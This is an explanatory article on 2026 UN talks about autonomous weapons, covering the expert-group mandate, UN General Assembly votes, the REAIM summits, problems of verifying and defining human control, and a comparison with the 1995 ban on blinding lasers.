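Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations refused to "negotiate" one, according to its Swiss president, Julien Thöni. The Turkish broadcaster A News explains that the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. It will cover how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the experts will recommend whether it should become a binding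 protocol, and no new restriction applies until then.

#### Progress or failure?

Thöni and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, both called the mandate a "significant achievement". According to A News, Nakamitsu stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

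Stop Killer Robots called the outcome "watered-down", and the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The coalition also complained that the conference had shut campaigners and other observers out of many discussions. Procedural disputes prevented the parties from formally reviewing the convention and its existing protocols.

As optimists point out, the experts now have a text to produce and a date by which to recommend its legal form. But Russia or the United States could still block a treaty in 2028, or decline to join one afterwards. The delay matters more than it would for a slower technology, because Russia and Ukraine can change their drones within weeks. The conference failed to meet the target of the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

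### What the UN votes show

In October, a month before the conference, 163 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. The committee decides by majority vote, so no single country can block a resolution, but the resolution is not binding.

The 163 states outnumber the convention's members, so at least 35 of them had no say in the consensus at Geneva. Fewer states supported a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 in favour during the conference, and other estimates range from nearly 100 to just over 100. Some governments may call for negotiations without wanting them to produce a treaty.

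Support has been wide for some time. In December 2024, 166 states in the full UN General Assembly voted for a milder resolution that arranged consultations on the subject, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The military power of the countries that object is therefore a bigger problem for campaigners than a shortage of supporters.

Governments could get round the objectors by negotiating a treaty elsewhere, and Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly. Governments went outside the convention to agree treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Most countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the great powers could restrain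 many smaller armies, but some members might leave for the same reason.

### The February summit on responsible military AI

Governments have also tried non-binding promises. The Netherlands and South Korea started summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague. A similar number endorsed the second summit's document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not.

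At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about 35 countries endorsed the final document, "Pathways to Action". The United States and China did not. These figures come from *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, a summary by the Mexican university UDLAP of an article by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. Russia was not invited to the first two summits and has never been part of this effort.

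Horowitz and Kahn blame the fall in support partly on uncertainty about alliances, especially within NATO. They warn that armies will adopt rules that are inconsistent with one another and find it harder to share lessons about safety. They also suggest that middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain could take the lead, which might help countries that want to follow good practice but don't know how.

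The summit is in some ways more discouraging than the Geneva talks. Its document created no inspections or legal duties, so fear of cheating can hardly explain why governments refused to endorse it. The American refusal more likely reflects the Trump administration's dislike of international rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, although he later told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate" safety rules.

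### Why limits are hard to agree

#### Inspectors can't see human control

A software update may allow a drone that needed a pilot's approval to attack by itself, so its hardware gives only limited evidence of whether it needs approval. A drone without an antenna, like those that Ukrainian experts examined in Zaporizhzhia, cannot receive a pilot's approval in flight. But a drone with an antenna may still be able to attack without approval. Inspectors could check its targeting code, but no army wants to show that code to a rival.

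One alternative is to check the records of attacks instead of the weapons. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a system that would work roughly like this:

1. Each weapon records what its sensors saw, what the operator saw and what the operator ordered.
2. The state keeps the record secret but gives an international body a short digital fingerprint of it.
3. If inspectors later question an attack, the state shows them the record.
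4. The inspectors compute the fingerprint again. If anyone has altered the record, the two will not match.

Inspectors would need to see only a sample of the records. Suppose a state carried out 10,000 attacks and 1 per cent had no human approval. A random sample of 300 would include at least one unapproved attack about 95 per cent of the time, since the chance of missing them all is roughly 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 5 per cent.

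The arithmetic works only if the state records every attack, but it could keep a secret stock of drones without recorders. The records would also prove only that somebody gave an order, so the officer with 18 seconds per target would pass the inspection unless the agreement also set a minimum review time. Such verification is therefore partly possible, but it would need cooperation that countries at war rarely offer.

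#### Countries mean different weapons

Many warships already carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a crew would be too slow. These guns fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, yet few governments want to give them up. Navies will resist a definition that includes them, but one as narrow as China's would exclude almost every weapon.

The Red Cross proposes a middle course that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. Automatic naval guns could remain in use, with restrictions, but Russia's V2U could not, because its software looks for people as well as vehicles. The rules would not cover most Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance, because a pilot chooses the target. The proposal is clear enough to classify these weapons, but Russia has an obvious reason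 to object, since it would have to give up a weapon it is using in a war.

#### Nobody knows who would gain

Governments find it harder to negotiate limits on a weapon when they do not know how much it will help them. The United States has the best chips and models, China has enormous manufacturing capacity, and Russia has years of combat experience with cheap drones. Each could believe that autonomous weapons will eventually favour it, or fear that they will favour its rivals, and either view makes waiting seem safer than signing an agreement. Whatever the great powers do, countries short of soldiers have a further reason to avoid committing themselves, because autonomous weapons could help make up for the shortage.

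### The ban on blinding lasers

Rivals have banned a weapon under this convention before. In the early 1990s the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, and a Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser for use against enemy soldiers' eyesight. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against such weapons. In September 1995 the United States changed its policy and renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. The following month the convention's parties adopted by consensus a protocol banning them. China joined it in 1998, Russia in 1999 and the United States in 2009.

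No army is known to have made blinding lasers a regular weapon since then. The ban probably deserves only part of the credit, because armies had other ways to disable an enemy and were not giving up much. Its conditions were also much more favourable than today's:

| | Blinding lasers in 1995 | Autonomous weapons in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Lasers designed to cause permanent blindness | Disputed |
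| Military value | Small | Potentially very large |
| Use in war | Almost none | Already under way in Ukraine |
| Permitted alternatives | Lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs | Remote control, which jamming can defeat |
| Signs of a violation | Distinctive injuries to the eye | Often none |
| Relations between the great powers | Fairly good after the Cold War | Hostile, with Russia at war |

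The protocol has no inspectors, which shows that countries can accept a ban without verification if they have little reason to cheat and a violation would be hard to hide. Neither condition holds for autonomous weapons. The United States changed its position before the final vote in 1995, so the consensus rule did not prevent agreement. The rule will matter much less in 2028 if the United States and Russia change their positions.

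A ban limited to weapons that target people would most closely resemble the laser protocol, since it would depend on what the weapon is designed to do and would still allow anti-missile guns. But an army could update the software of a drone that recognises only vehicles so that it also recognises people. A surgeon can often tell that a laser damaged an eye, but shrapnel from the drone would look the same with either version of the software.
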